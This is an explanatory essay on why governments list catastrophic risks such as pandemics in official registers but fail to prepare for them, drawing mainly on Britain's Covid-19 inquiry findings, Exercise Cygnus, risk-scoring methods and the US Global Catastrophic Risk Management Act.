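# Why governments acknowledge catastrophic risks and then fail to act on them

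## What it means for a government to acknowledge a risk and to act on it

Many governments keep assessments of the disasters that could strike their countries, such as epidemics, floods and terrorist attacks. Officials write these assessments to prompt preparation, but countries have repeatedly been underprepared for disasters that their own governments had described years before.

Pandemics in Britain are a well-documented case. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first findings of the public inquiry into Covid-19, records that officials described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials briefed him on his first day. They estimated the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any given year, which comes to about one in four over a decade, and the deaths in a severe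 one at 750,000. They added that they had contingency plans and were working to keep them up to date. The coronavirus reached Britain within two years, and by June 2023 the official count of deaths involving Covid-19 was above 225,000. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concludes that the country was ill prepared for any kind of catastrophic emergency.

Nobody can say how many of those deaths better preparation would have prevented. Hallett says it might have avoided some of the harm to people and some of the financial cost, but she agrees with her expert witnesses that it would have been unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown disease on that scale. Even so, the government had kept one kind of pandemic at the top of its list of risks for fifteen years and had not made many of the preparations that ranking implied.

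### Acknowledgement, action and preparation

A government acknowledges a risk when it states in an official document that a serious danger exists. A scientist's warning or a minister's passing remark does not count. The document may be a strategy, an intelligence assessment, an international declaration or the report of an exercise, in which officials rehearse an emergency to find weaknesses in their plans. Often it is a risk register, a list of dangers that officials usually score for likelihood and impact. Britain has a classified assessment of around 120 risks and has published a summary of it, the National Risk Register, since 2008. A secret entry still counts as acknowledgement because the people who could act on it can read it.

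The 750,000 deaths came from a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the severe but plausible version of a danger that planners have to prepare for, not a forecast. The 3% annual chance covers mild pandemics as well as severe ones, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two figures and expect 22,500 deaths a year. Officials derived the 3% from the three pandemics of the twentieth century, whose estimated British death tolls are about 228,000 for 1918, 5,000 for 1957 and 37,500 for 1968.

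Action means a change that lowers the risk or the harm, such as spending money, granting powers, buying stocks, training staff or restricting what people or firms may do. Preparation is action taken before the disaster to prevent it or limit the damage. British officials were preparing when they drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill after an exercise in 2016. The Coronavirus Act of 2020, which they based on that draft, was action but came too late to be preparation. A new strategy or committee is only acknowledgement until it leads to such a change. Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between what organisations say and plan and what they do, which can last a long time.

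### Failing to foresee and failing to act

The British case is complicated because Covid-19 fell outside the influenza scenario. Officials had a separate scenario for other new infectious diseases, and in 2019 they put its toll at 200 deaths, against 820,000 for influenza. Some witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Hallett disagrees. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and in her view another at pandemic scale was foreseeable. If she is right, officials failed to foresee a foreseeable danger, which is a different fault from failing to act on one already on their list.

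A rough way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the country would have coped if the danger it had listed had been the one that came. If so, its only fault was one of foresight. Britain failed in both ways, because its plans would also have been inadequate for an influenza pandemic in early 2020. *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, reports that a cross-government group reviewed pandemic plans in February and March 2020 and judged 82% of them unable to meet the demands of any actual incident.

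It is often hard to tell whether someone failed to notice a risk or noticed it and failed to act. Max Bazerman, a Harvard scholar of decision making, felt vaguely uneasy when government lawyers pressed him to weaken his testimony in a case against the tobacco industry, but he did not act on the feeling. In the Harvard Gazette's *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014), he asked "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" and thought the answer often lay somewhere in the middle. Officials who only partly notice a danger are probably common.

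A government may also understand a risk and decide to accept it. That decision should be on record, for instance as a minister's approval of a stated level of remaining risk. The National Audit Office saw no evidence that the British government had agreed on such a level for a pandemic before Covid-19, so Britain's level of readiness in 2020 does not appear from the record to have been a deliberate choice.

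### The steps from acknowledgement to action

A government takes six steps to get from listing a risk in a register to having a country that can cope with it. It names the risk, makes someone responsible for it, funds the work, takes the legal powers it needs, builds the preparation into working practice and tests the result. Each step leaves its own evidence, and a government can appear to take any of them without doing so.

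| Step | Evidence that the government took it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A dated entry in an official document, at roughly the scale of harm that could come | A passing remark; an entry for a much milder version of the danger |
| Owner | A particular minister or body that has to prepare, and somebody with authority to check | Responsibility spread over many bodies |
| Funding | Money spent, posts filled, stocks in the warehouse | A promise, or staff whom managers can move to other work |
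| Legal powers | A law or rule in force, or a reasoned finding that existing law is enough | A consultation; a draft bill counts in part |
| Working practice | Plans that staff know and can carry out, training, changed routines | A plan on file |
| Testing | An exercise or inspection, then repairs, then another test | An exercise whose lessons nobody carries out |

The six steps are in logical order, but governments don't always take them in that order. Some dangers need no new law. A government can also complete all six steps for the wrong version of a danger, so evidence that it completed them all shows effort but does not guarantee safety.

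Britain was good at acknowledging risks, at least for influenza. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Catherine Rhodes of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the British government "ahead of its peers" in national risk assessment. All 38 local emergency planning forums in England also listed influenza on their own risk registers.

Responsibility for the wider effects of a pandemic was less clear. The health department was responsible for the health effects, but a pandemic also closes schools and stops trade. In 2021 the National Audit Office was still recommending that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, establish who leads on such wide-ranging risks. The Cabinet Office's planning unit had no remit to formally inspect other departments' plans, though its officials said they could put pressure on those departments.

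The record on money and staffing is mixed. There was a stockpile of protective equipment, which staff used in 2020, but the same planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time posts to preparing for leaving the European Union without a deal. Northern Ireland's health department was more candid than most. In its 2018/19 risk register, it warned that the health and care sector might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. It then did too little about this, and the inquiry heard that it lacked the resources.

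The greatest shortfall the auditors documented was in working practice. Reviewers found 82% of plans inadequate, and only 9 of 76 dealt mostly or fully with the loss of suppliers or delivery partners. After Exercise Winter Willow in 2007, the organisers had warned that organisations needed to coordinate their business continuity plans with those of their partners, but the auditors still could not find such coordination in most of the plans they read.

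The evidence for each step has to be independent of the government's own account, because an official statement that preparation has taken place is only another acknowledgement of the risk, and it may be false. In risk assessments between 2008 and 2019, for example, British officials repeatedly wrote that the health department had developed a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for the plan, the government produced only interim documents from two health agencies, and she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

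### Predictable surprises

The best-known general account of such failures comes from Bazerman and Watkins, two management scholars, in their book *Predictable Surprises* (2004). A predictable surprise is an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate the event and its consequences. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, draws four conditions from the book:

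- Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself.
- Members of the organisation realise that it is getting worse.
- Fixing it costs a good deal now and brings no immediate benefit.
- People prefer to keep an arrangement that still functions, and a minority with something to lose works against change.

Irons applied the conditions to the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. In 2001, the federal emergency agency had ranked a hurricane there among the three most likely catastrophic disasters facing the United States. The levees dated from a 1965 law that required protection only against a moderate storm. The wetlands that shielded the city were disappearing, and one local official estimated that their loss had in effect brought the sea about twenty miles closer since 1965. The second condition fits New Orleans closely but fits influenza less well, since British officials gave the same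 annual odds year after year.

Bazerman and Watkins sort the causes into three groups. Bazerman, in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), sets them out with examples.

The cognitive causes are habits of individual judgement. People are too optimistic, discount the future heavily and underestimate their own share of the blame. They also object more to harm they cause than to harm they allow. In one experiment, many people said they would not vaccinate children against a disease expected to kill 10 in 10,000, even though the vaccine would kill fewer. People also hesitate to pay for protection against something they have never witnessed. This helps to explain why a focusing event, a sudden and visible disaster that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda, can prompt action when years of reports have not. The United States, for example, created an Office of Homeland Security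 only after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Organisational causes come from how institutions divide up work. Several American agencies each held some of the information that might have helped to stop the September 11 attacks, but preventing such an attack was no one's specific job. Incentives make the problem worse, because leaders rarely get credit for averting a disaster the public had never heard of.

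The political causes of inaction come from unequal pressure. A small group that would bear the cost of prevention lobbies hard, donates to campaigns or calls for more study, while the many people who would benefit hardly notice. Voters are also likely to oppose an elected official who imposes costs now to prevent a danger they do not yet feel.

Bazerman insists that the three groups work together, and that fixing one leaves the others in place. He and Watkins also name three tasks for leaders, which are recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. These correspond loosely to the six steps: recognition is naming the risk, prioritisation is mainly giving it an owner and a budget, and mobilisation covers most of the rest. The tasks help to locate a failure. Bazerman argues that before the 2001 attacks the Clinton administration had recognised the threat to aviation but did not give it priority,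 and that the Bush administration later failed to recognise it. He thinks that Clinton and his vice-president may well have recognised the danger of climate change and wanted to act, but could not do so without Congress. In such cases the government is several bodies, which may be at different steps.

The phrase "all the information" overstates what leaders knew before the 2001 attacks. Bazerman himself grants that nobody knew terrorists would use four airliners against New York and Washington. Leaders knew of a weakness that someone could exploit, and if that is enough, the definition covers almost any disaster. Most of the examples are also disasters that happened, which leaves out the known weaknesses that never led to anything. Bazerman writes that sealing every cockpit door, for about $1 billion, would have prevented the attacks. That may be true, but an official in 2000 would have been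 comparing that billion with the cost of dealing with many other dangers, most of which did not materialise that year. His use of the idea on climate change is fairer in this respect, because he made his prediction before the worst of the harm.

### Warning and response

Scholars of war had identified a similar problem. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) examined attempts to head off conflicts before they turn violent. They reported that specialists agreed that prevention depends on early warning of a developing crisis. But a warning helps only if someone with the power to act receives it, believes it and accepts the trouble of responding. The distance between warning and response has become known as the warning-response gap. Researchers have since made forecasts of conflict more accurate, many of them assuming that a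 more accurate warning would bring a prompter response, but they still complain that decision makers make little use of the results.

Saying that a government missed an opportunity is a stronger claim than saying it failed to act on a warning, because it requires identifying a measure that the government could have taken at the time and that would probably have helped. This is fairly easy for the British pandemic plans, since the 2007 exercise had produced a specific instruction, but it may be very hard for a civil war in which outsiders had few means of influence.

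How a government can act on a risk depends largely on the kind of warning it has. With a strategic warning, it knows that a type of attack or disaster is likely, but not when, where or how it will happen. A tactical warning is specific enough for the government to know what to do, where and when. The 2001 ranking of a New Orleans hurricane was a strategic warning. Forecasts of Katrina's path in the last days before landfall were tactical, and the president declared an emergency based on them before the storm arrived. A government can move buses and people in two days, but rebuilding a levee, training nurses or passing a law takes longer, so the slowest and often the most valuable preparation has to begin on strategic warning alone.

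Waiting for something more definite is still tempting. Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, an essay for American intelligence officers, disputed the common belief that evidence of an enemy attack becomes steadily better and more plentiful as the attack approaches. Anyone who believes this will think it prudent to wait. Organisations that receive a credible warning with uncertain timing will most likely do nothing, according to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, which also reports that leaders often dismiss more specific warnings.

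## How official risk assessments are made and what they leave undecided

Officials make many choices before a danger reaches ministers as an entry in a risk register, and those choices affect which preparations look necessary. Britain has documented its process well. It uses the same method for its classified assessment and its public register, whose latest edition came out in July 2026 and covers 95 risks.

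### From a proposed risk to a score

The Cabinet Office begins by asking experts inside and outside government which dangers belong on the list. Each danger gets an owner, normally the department that deals with the subject day to day, so the energy department owns the risk of a national power failure.

The owner then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario from evidence such as intelligence, data or historical precedent. For pandemic influenza, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of the sick would die. In a population of 60 million, that makes 750,000 deaths, the figure Hancock heard in 2018. In a population of 65.6 million, it makes 820,000, the figure in the 2019 assessment. The calculation leaves out anything the government might do to reduce infections.

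Officials next estimate the chance that the scenario will occur within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, because those threats change faster. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives five likelihood bands, which are wide when converted to annual chances.

| Score | Chance over the period | Annual chance, accidents and natural hazards | Annual chance, malicious acts |
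|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

The 3% annual chance of a pandemic means a 97% chance of getting through one year without one, and about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of getting through five. The chance of at least one pandemic in five years is therefore about 14%, which scores 4. If the annual chance were 2% or 4%, the five-year chance would be about 10% or 18%, and the score would still be 4. Some comparisons are also misleading because natural hazards and terrorist attacks are scored over different time periods, so a natural hazard with a 2% annual chance scores 4 while a terrorist attack with the same annual chance scores 3.

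The choice of scenario affects the score even more. The score is supposed to describe the worst case, but the 3% includes mild pandemics. The UK Government's *Health security risk assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), which uses a similar method, rates the likelihood of the worst-case scenario itself within five years. The twentieth century had three pandemics, and the two after 1918 killed far fewer people. If pandemics as severe as 1918's come once a century, the chance of one within five years is 4.9%, just below the threshold. By counting only those, an official could lower the score to 3 without any new evidence about viruses.

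Officials score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. They consider the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they concentrate on harm inside Britain even when the event happens abroad. The most severe consequences drive the overall score. Because 5 is the maximum, a disaster that barely qualifies for a 5 gets the same score as one ten times worse.

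Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies then challenge the results, and the Cabinet Office plots each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

### What an entry obliges anyone to do

An entry in the national register has little legal force of its own. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and other local bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and maintain plans, but it puts no equivalent general duty on central government departments. Government policy instead assigns each risk to a "lead government department", which plans for it.

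Hallett recommended abolishing the lead department arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office in charge. The government kept the arrangement but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside the lead department. In its July 2025 progress report, the government said the two jointly lead on each such risk and promised to publish minimum expectations for lead departments by the end of that year (UK Government, 2025).

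A risk at the top of the national register can rank much lower on the registers of other public bodies. In March 2026 the board of NHS England, which runs the health service, asked why its register of strategic risks included cyberattack but not pandemic. Marsh and Lester (2026) replied in *Risk management*, a paper for the board, that a pandemic was a high risk for the country but a lower one for the organisation because of the measures already in place. There is some logic in this, since the two registers serve different purposes, but the rating depended on the organisation's confidence in its own preparations. After a review, the responsible team moved pandemic preparedness up to the operational register, one level below the strategic one.

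### Ranking dangers and choosing what to buy

In the 2026 grid, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply are in the same cell, with both rated catastrophic and given a 5–25% chance over five years. A minister can tell from this that both deserve attention but not which to fund first, because the grid doesn't include the cost of reducing either risk.

Suppose two risks in the same cell each have a 14% chance of happening in five years and would cost the country £20 billion. The expected loss from each is £2.8 billion, so halving the chance is worth £1.4 billion. Spending £50 million to halve the first risk would return 28 times the money, but spending £5 billion to halve the second would lose money unless the protection lasted about eighteen years. Reducing a risk several cells lower might be a better use of money than either, if the remedy is cheap enough.

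Officials designed the register to compare dangers, so none of this is a fault in it. Deciding what to spend requires a second analysis, of possible remedies and their costs, and listing a risk in the register does not oblige anyone to do that analysis.

### How a correct entry misdirected planning

Influenza deserved its high place on the British register because it had caused four pandemics between 1918 and 2009. In 2011, after the mild swine flu pandemic, the government and the devolved administrations published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, which was still the country's only pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. The strategy said that officials could adapt its plans to another infectious disease, such as SARS, and so in effect assumed that preparing for flu would be enough to prepare the country for other diseases.

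Many of the plans followed from the way influenza spreads. People with flu typically infect others within two or three days, which leaves little time to find and isolate their contacts. The strategy said that nobody could halt a new flu virus and that trying would waste public health resources. The plan was instead to treat the sick, using stockpiled antiviral drugs and later a vaccine, and to manage the deaths, while healthy people carried on with normal life as far as possible. Hancock told the inquiry that the doctrine had been to prepare for the consequences of a disaster, including the need for body bags and burial places, and that this was completely wrong.

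A government that expects a disease to spread too fast to contain has no reason to build a system for testing people in large numbers, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. The separate entry for other new diseases did not justify one either, since existing public health teams could probably contain an outbreak that killed 200 people. When a disease arrived that fell between these two scenarios, the country lacked the means to contain it. Exercise Cygnus, the large rehearsal of 2016, also used an influenza scenario.

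The new coronavirus generally took longer than flu to pass from one person to the next, which gave contact tracing a better chance of working, although people could spread it before they had symptoms. Britain stopped routine tracing in the community on 12 March 2020, when its laboratories could run only a few thousand tests a day. Eleven days later the government ordered people to stay at home, which Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable" and which the 2011 strategy had not planned for. She concludes that the government virtually abandoned the strategy at its first encounter with the pandemic. Among the main failures, she lists the lack of a system for testing, tracing and isolation that officials could expand. A better system might not have prevented a lockdown altogether, but it would have given ministers another option to try first.

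Hallett recommends that officials stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. She wants them to consider both how to prevent an emergency and how to deal with its effects, and to take account of what the country can do. In its January 2025 reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario alone and said its guidance required departments to consider several. It still defended a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the right benchmark for generic capabilities, meaning those useful in many kinds of emergency.

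That defence is reasonable for deciding how much of something to have. Protective equipment bought for a severe flu pandemic is also useful in a milder one, and against other respiratory diseases. The defence is weaker for deciding which capabilities a country needs. A more severe flu scenario would have justified more hospital beds and mortuary space, but it would not have justified any contact tracers.

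The government also promised that by 2026 it would pilot a method the Royal Academy of Engineering had proposed, which starts from how prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is. In July 2025 it was still assembling a group of experts to advise on the pilot. The pandemic scenario has become less specific. The 2026 edition covers an unknown pathogen, "disease X", and still assumes that up to half the population could fall ill.

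### Scores for readiness and what happened in 2020

Outside experts also overrated Britain's readiness. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand, which later had one of the lowest Covid-19 death rates of any rich country, came 35th. The researchers relied on public information, so a published plan could earn points even if staff would have struggled to carry it out.

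Early studies of the index were unfavourable. Abbey and colleagues (2020), in PLOS ONE, compared the scores of OECD countries, most of them rich, with their results in the first months of the pandemic and found that the scores did not predict the results. A later analysis in The Lancet (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, it found no meaningful link between measures of preparedness and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

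Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in BMJ Global Health, found instead that countries with higher scores had lower mortality when they adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which count deaths above the normal number whatever their recorded cause. Poor countries tend to have low scores, but they also tend to have young populations and incomplete death records, which lower their reported deaths and make well-prepared countries look worse by comparison. Even after the corrections, the United States did much worse than expected from its score. Some of the researchers had helped to build the index, which is a reason for caution, but their corrections address real problems in the earlier comparisons.

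The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Countries worldwide differ enormously in their laboratories and trained staff, and having more of them may well save lives. But the index could still be a poor guide to differences between rich countries, and the two countries it ranked highest in 2019 did badly.

### Why registers seldom move politicians

Early in the pandemic, Chris Tyler, a former head of the British Parliament's science advice office, co-wrote an article for The Conversation listing six possible reasons for inaction. Two of them, short electoral cycles and the lack of credit for averting a disaster, resemble causes that Bazerman and Watkins had described.

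Past experience also made the warnings less convincing. Severe pandemics were beyond living memory, and the recent outbreaks had done little damage in Western countries. Some politicians thought scientists had raised false alarms over bird flu and swine flu. Tyler thought it also hurt that pandemics often appeared on the same chart as space weather, a real hazard that sounds like science fiction to many people.

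Tyler's remaining reasons concern the registers themselves. A long list and a crowded chart give an impression of precision and control, which can reassure readers who ought to be worried. Others may notice how many assumptions lie behind the scores and dismiss the whole assessment as speculation. A register can also embarrass a government that fails to prepare for a risk listed in it, and Tyler thinks this is why some countries, including New Zealand, had not published theirs.

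These suggestions are informed but untested. Tyler recommends publication, partly because governments that keep their registers secret face less pressure to act. Britain and New Zealand fit that argument poorly. Britain published its register but was ill prepared for the pandemic, while New Zealand kept its own private and had far fewer deaths in the first years. New Zealand's isolation and rapid border closure probably mattered more than either country's policy on publication.

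### The American law of 2022

The United States tried to connect assessment and preparation by law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022, requires the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. The law gives the secretary one year to report to Congress and requires a new report every ten years. Each report must contain expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences.

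The department commissioned the work from RAND, a research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) came out in late October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due. It covers nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence, and concludes that overall global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

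The researchers could estimate the likelihood of some of these dangers but not others. Geological evidence suggests that a supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to above 80%. For AI, the researchers found little evidence from which to estimate likelihood. They chose not to focus on probabilities, although Congress had asked for them. A single total would have been hard to defend given such a range, but without one Congress still lacks a common scale for comparing the six dangers.

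Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans for a catastrophic risk once adequate evidence supports the assessment, and that they adapt plans to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. Evidence on engineered pandemics is poor, so a department could use the first recommendation to justify waiting to plan for them, or the second to justify starting now.

The Act also requires officials to prepare without waiting for better evidence. They must develop a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe and add it as an annex to the federal government's standing emergency plans. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced catastrophic incident annex* requires planners to assume that critical infrastructure has failed at several levels, that state and local governments may barely be functioning, and that the armed forces cannot give much help.

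FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so officials can delay both steps indefinitely by not completing it. An earlier version of the bill, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would also have required a committee to report on whether plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each risk. The final law does not include this in its list of what the assessment must cover.

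Public documents do not show whether FEMA has completed either the strategy or the exercise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated in July, describes a 2024 exercise about a hurricane in Hawaii and one that began in April 2026 about terrorist cyberattacks on infrastructure. The second is closer to the conditions in the Act, but the briefing does not describe either as a test of the Act's strategy. FEMA does not publish the results of these exercises, so there might be little public evidence of a test even if FEMA had completed one.

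## What happens to the lessons of emergency exercises

After an exercise, officials write down what went wrong and are supposed to fix it before a real emergency comes. Outsiders can rarely see whether they did. In Britain, however, the Covid-19 Inquiry had legal powers to obtain internal records, so outsiders can trace what happened to the lessons of one large exercise over more than three years.

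### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus took place from 18 to 20 October 2016. Officials began planning it in 2014, postponed it because of the Ebola outbreak and started again in December 2015. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved administrations, the health service, six prisons and eight of the 42 local planning forums.

The scenario opened in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. Up to half the population would be affected, between 200,000 and 400,000 people would die, and a vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived. Participants worked from their usual offices by telephone and email, and the exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Ministers attended two of them, one of which was chaired by the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt.

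The organisers finished their report in July 2017, and the government later released it as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020). They judged the command arrangements sound but the country's plans, policies and capability "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They had four main findings:

- Nobody had an overview of the response. Some plans and organisations named in the 2011 influenza strategy no longer existed, and some bodies had no written plan at all. The organisers proposed a single "concept of operations" setting out who would do what.
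- Many legal requirements would get in the way during a severe pandemic, and officials should work out beforehand which ones to relax.
- Participants had made unsupported assumptions about how the public would react, for instance to mass burials or to rules on which patients hospitals would stop treating.
- Services could not expand enough in some areas. The health service planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, and local responders doubted that care providers could support them.

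Beneath these were 22 detailed lessons, many of them addressed to particular departments.

Because the scenario began in week seven, nobody rehearsed stopping the disease at the start, and none of the 22 lessons called for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Exercise Alice, a smaller rehearsal eight months earlier, was closer to what happened in 2020 because it dealt with a coronavirus, MERS. Its follow-up actions included a briefing paper on South Korea's response to MERS and planning for quarantine. Hallett found that the health department never assigned Alice's actions to anyone and completed neither of these two.

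### The 22 lessons in June 2020

In June 2020, officials counted eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress, according to a government status paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Fourteen lessons were therefore still incomplete more than three and a half years after the exercise.

The unfinished work on social care probably mattered most. Officials had written a policy paper on how the sector could take on more people, and by February 2019 had sent out a draft community care strategy for comment. The department then moved the staff to preparations for leaving the European Union, and work stopped on the next stage, which included guidance for care providers and a study of how to find more buildings and carers. In 2020 the government told hospitals to discharge patients quickly once they no longer needed acute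 care, which put care services under the kind of pressure local responders had worried about in 2016.

Schools are a clearer case of a lesson that was only partly acted on. The Department for Education was supposed to study how closing schools would affect society. It also helped to draft a legal power to close them, and officials marked that task as complete, but the study was still in progress in June 2020. Ministers therefore had the power ready before they had properly assessed how closures would affect children and working parents.

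There were also smaller gaps. In the exercise, "repatriation" of Britons abroad had meant bringing home the dead, and nobody had assessed how a pandemic would affect borders and air travel. In November 2019, the board overseeing the work heard that the capacity to manage excess deaths was likely to be well below planning assumptions in some areas. Failing to finish two of the lessons made little difference, because they concerned antiviral drugs for influenza.

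The count of eight completed lessons overstates what was done. Officials marked the lessons on expanding hospital care and on choosing whom to treat as complete based on internal briefing papers, but in November 2019 the health service was still writing the guidance that hospitals would use. Still, some of the finished work proved useful. Ministers had the draft Pandemic Influenza Bill to work from, a new ethics group advised on fair access to treatment, and the prison service drew on its own review of its readiness.

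### How the work stalled

In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, chaired a sub-committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet committee on security, to discuss what to do after Cygnus. It agreed to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. Hallett points out that the minutes do not mention the exercise's central conclusion, that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. This may be partly because the final report was still five months away.

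The following month, at the sub-committee's request, the Cabinet Office and the health department set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan covered health and social care, excess deaths, staff absence, communications and the draft bill, but left out all three ideas that ministers had agreed to pursue. This may have been the most harmful omission, because work on controlling transmission could have revealed the lack of testing and tracing, which officials could have overlooked even if they completed all 22 lessons.

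The board soon fell behind. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned that the programme had too few resources. The original deadline was early 2018. In April 2018, Hunt and the Cabinet Office minister David Lidington told colleagues that much had been achieved but more remained to do, and promised another update in early 2019.

By then the government was preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union, under the name Operation Yellowhammer. In November 2018 Hammond told the board that this work had grown significantly over the previous few months. The chair reminded members that giving one subject priority should not mean neglecting others. The board did not meet again for a year. In January 2019 Hammond's unit paused everything except no-deal planning and a few essential activities, and by January 2020 the pandemic programme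 was two years late. The ministerial sub-committee that had ordered the programme had not met since February 2017.

Hancock, who succeeded Hunt in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because it meant there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". He had reason to think so, since officials had told him that preparations were under way. But a board can exist for years without meeting, and a minister who is told only that it exists cannot know whether it meets.

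The order of the tasks made the delay worse, because one stalled task could hold up many others. Officials could not finish a new pandemic strategy until every other strand of the board's work was complete. The concept of operations depended on the new strategy, and so did much of the guidance for the public and for care providers. The Welsh government also appears to have waited for London to update the strategy before doing its own work.

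Scotland and Northern Ireland also fell behind. Scotland's board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, and Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 lessons when the pandemic began. Northern Ireland paused its work on health and social care throughout 2019 to concentrate on Yellowhammer. That November, an official there described the state of the civil contingencies branch as "dire" after years of too little investment.

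### Operation Yellowhammer and the shortage of resources

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister in 2019, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and could move them to the pandemic response. Michael Gove, who was also in the cabinet, agreed. Other witnesses described larger stocks of critical medicines, closer relations with industry and a better understanding of supply chains. The status paper supports some of this, because it records that no-deal planning improved the flow of information from local areas and care providers.

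Hallett accepts that there were benefits, but argues that a system that has to stop preparing for one emergency to prepare for another is under constant strain and will struggle more as emergencies overlap. The two positions are compatible, because Yellowhammer added to what a government needs in almost any crisis, such as spare staff and medicines, while plans specific to a pandemic stalled. Extra civil servants could help carry out a plan for care homes, but in early 2020 much of that plan had yet to be written.

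Hallett identifies four causes of inaction. The one witnesses raised most often was the shortage of resources and how officials allocated them. Hallett concludes that the work would have been late even without Yellowhammer. Hammond had reported a lack of resources in August 2017, and by April 2018 the programme had already missed its deadline, seven months before Hammond told the board how far no-deal planning had grown.

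A more general shortage explains more, because Hammond was complaining about exactly that in 2017. Such a shortage also seems to have been normal. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 in which competing demands had forced officials to change priorities, or roughly two a year. Managers can therefore expect any programme lasting several years to lose staff. They can protect some posts from reassignment, though that leaves fewer people to respond to emergencies.

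But several of the failures would have cost almost nothing to avoid. Someone in the health department could have assigned the actions from Exercise Alice. A briefing paper on South Korea would probably have taken one or two officials a few weeks. Ministers could have held another meeting of the sub-committee, and the board could have copied three agreed points into its work plan. More money might have helped officials get round to these things, but a lack of it is unlikely to explain why they weren't done.

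### Bureaucracy, memory and openness

Hallett's second cause is bureaucracy. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly revealed the same problems with testing, tracing, isolation, border controls and the capacity of health and social care. In June 2003, for example, Exercise Shipshape followed Britain's first confirmed SARS case and drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and the need for a care homes strategy. In her view, officials kept writing reports and plans and setting up committees instead of providing the laboratories and staff that would have solved the problems, and their jargon disguised unfinished tasks.

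There is strong evidence that exercises kept producing the same lessons, but it is less clear that bureaucracy was the cause. An official with no budget for laboratories can still write guidance, so the number of documents may reflect a shortage of money. Even so, officials did harm when they marked a lesson as complete because a paper existed, since this gave senior people one less reason to ask whether hospitals could do what the paper described.

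The third cause is the loss of institutional memory as ministers and officials change jobs. The organisers of Cygnus found that local bodies were relying on already fading memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Lost memory could also help to explain why so little remained in 2016 of the lessons of SARS. It is a much weaker explanation for what happened to the lessons of Cygnus, because the people best placed to remember them stayed. Hunt remained at the health department for 21 months after the exercise, while Hammond and the department's most senior official, Christopher Wormald, were both in post before it and still there when Covid-19 arrived.

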